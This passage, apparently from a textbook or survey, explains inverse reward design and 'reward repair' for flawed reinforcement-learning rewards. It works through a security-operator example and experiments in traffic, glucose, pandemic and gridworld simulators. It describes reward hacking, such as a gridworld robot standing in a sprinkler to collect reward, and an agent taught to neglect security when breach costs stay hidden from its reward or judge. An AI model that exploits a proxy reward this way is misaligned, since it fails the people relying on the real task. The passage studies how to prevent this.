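Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed another approach in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. It infers which true objectives would have led a sensible designer to write that reward and acts cautiously where those objectives differ.

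Suppose the operator sells shoes, and its reward correctly charges 300 for a breach of customer records. Later the company starts selling medical devices and stores health records, which the designer never considered. The agent can save 5 per period by moving them to a cheaper server, but this raises the chance of a breach by one percentage point. Under the reward as written, the move gains 5 − 3 = 2. But a designer who thought leaked health records cost 3,000 would have written the same reward for a shoe shop, which has no health records, and under that objective the move loses 25. An agent that guards against the worst plausible objective leaves the records where they are or asks before moving them.

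The method needs a set of candidate objectives, and at least one of them has to distinguish health records from other records. It also assumes that the reward worked well where the designer developed it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in their test environments, where the proxy leads to bad behaviour from the outset. It also fails in the original operator example. Breaches happened in that simulator and the reward ignored them, so an agent that assumed the designer was competent would conclude that breaches don't matter.

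### Learning the missing term from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the flawed reward and learn a correction to add to it:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record several runs by this agent and several by a reference policy. For every pair with one run from each, a judge says which run is better.
3. Train a neural network to supply a correction that makes the reward agree with the judge. Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the correction should stay near zero. Where it ranked a pair wrongly, the correction should lower the score of the worse run, not raise the score of the better one.
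4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic simulator and in a gridworld, 1,521 in the glucose simulator and 6,241 in the pandemic simulator. Every run from one policy was paired with every run from the other, so 19 runs from each gave 361 pairs. The judge was a program that knew the true reward and made occasional random errors. A human judge who needed a minute per pair would take about 6 hours to complete one round in the traffic simulator and 104 hours in the pandemic simulator.

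The researchers compared their method, reward repair, with five others. One kept the agent near the reference policy and used no feedback. Two learned a whole reward from comparisons, and two learned a correction in a more conventional way; in each pair, only one method kept the agent near the reference policy. After two rounds of feedback, reward repair was well ahead of all five in every environment except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. When the researchers repeated the feedback methods with nine seeds, none of the alternatives significantly beat reward repair after the first round.

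The gridworld shows why the reference policy helps. A robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. One conventional method compared only the agent's own runs, which all went to the sprinkler. Runs that watered more tomatoes on the way won their comparisons, so the method raised the reward for those tomato squares and the robot never explored the rest of the board. The method that learned a reward from scratch learned that standing on tomato squares was good, so its robot stayed on one. A reference policy that goes elsewhere provides the contrast these methods lacked. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since a randomly initialised one worked about as well.

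Reward repair couldn't fix a random reward in the gridworld, so the original reward has to contain some information about the task. Performance there also fell when the judge was much less reliable. In the glucose simulator, the patient eventually ended up worse off when the agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer than it had during the repair.

For the operator, the judge's knowledge matters most. The program that acted as judge in these experiments always had access to the missing cost, but a human judge may not. Suppose someone compares 40 periods of no security with 40 periods at x = 2/3. The first brings in revenue of 4,000 but has about eight breaches, which cost 2,400. The second brings in 2,933 and loses about 267 to breaches. A judge who sees the breaches should prefer the second. If the breaches stay hidden for a year, the judge sees only 4,000 against 2,933 and teaches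 the agent to neglect security.

### Whether this only moves the problem

*Correlated Proxies* argues against constrained training because it shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. The same objection applies to every method in this section, including the paper's own. The designer must choose a baseline for an impact penalty, a trusted policy for regularisation, an angle for early stopping, candidate objectives for inverse reward design, and a judge for reward repair. A designer who overlooked a cost when writing the reward can overlook it again when making any of these choices.

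Some of these inputs take little knowledge to supply. Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary reward automatically, and reward repair worked with a random reference policy. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the problem of defining side effects with the simpler one of defining possible future tasks, and counts reaching any state as a possible task. This approach works well for vases and green cells but poorly for security, which somebody has to keep working at. A generic penalty can stop an agent from damaging what is already there, but it contains no information about what needs regular maintenance. The 2018 paper describes the behaviour its method ensures as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent.

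Information about unlisted costs may already exist in a form that nobody has to write down. Staff who install updates every week may never have explained why, but an agent that stays near their policy keeps the habit even if the audit missed it. Learning from comparisons draws on people's ability to recognise a bad outcome that they didn't think to list. Comparisons can also correct a trusted policy that is careless. When losses take too long to show up in a comparison, staying near a careful policy can still protect against them.

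Neither source helps with a cost that the staff have always neglected and the judge can't see. The operator would first have to make it visible, for instance by paying testers to attack the service and report what they were able to access.
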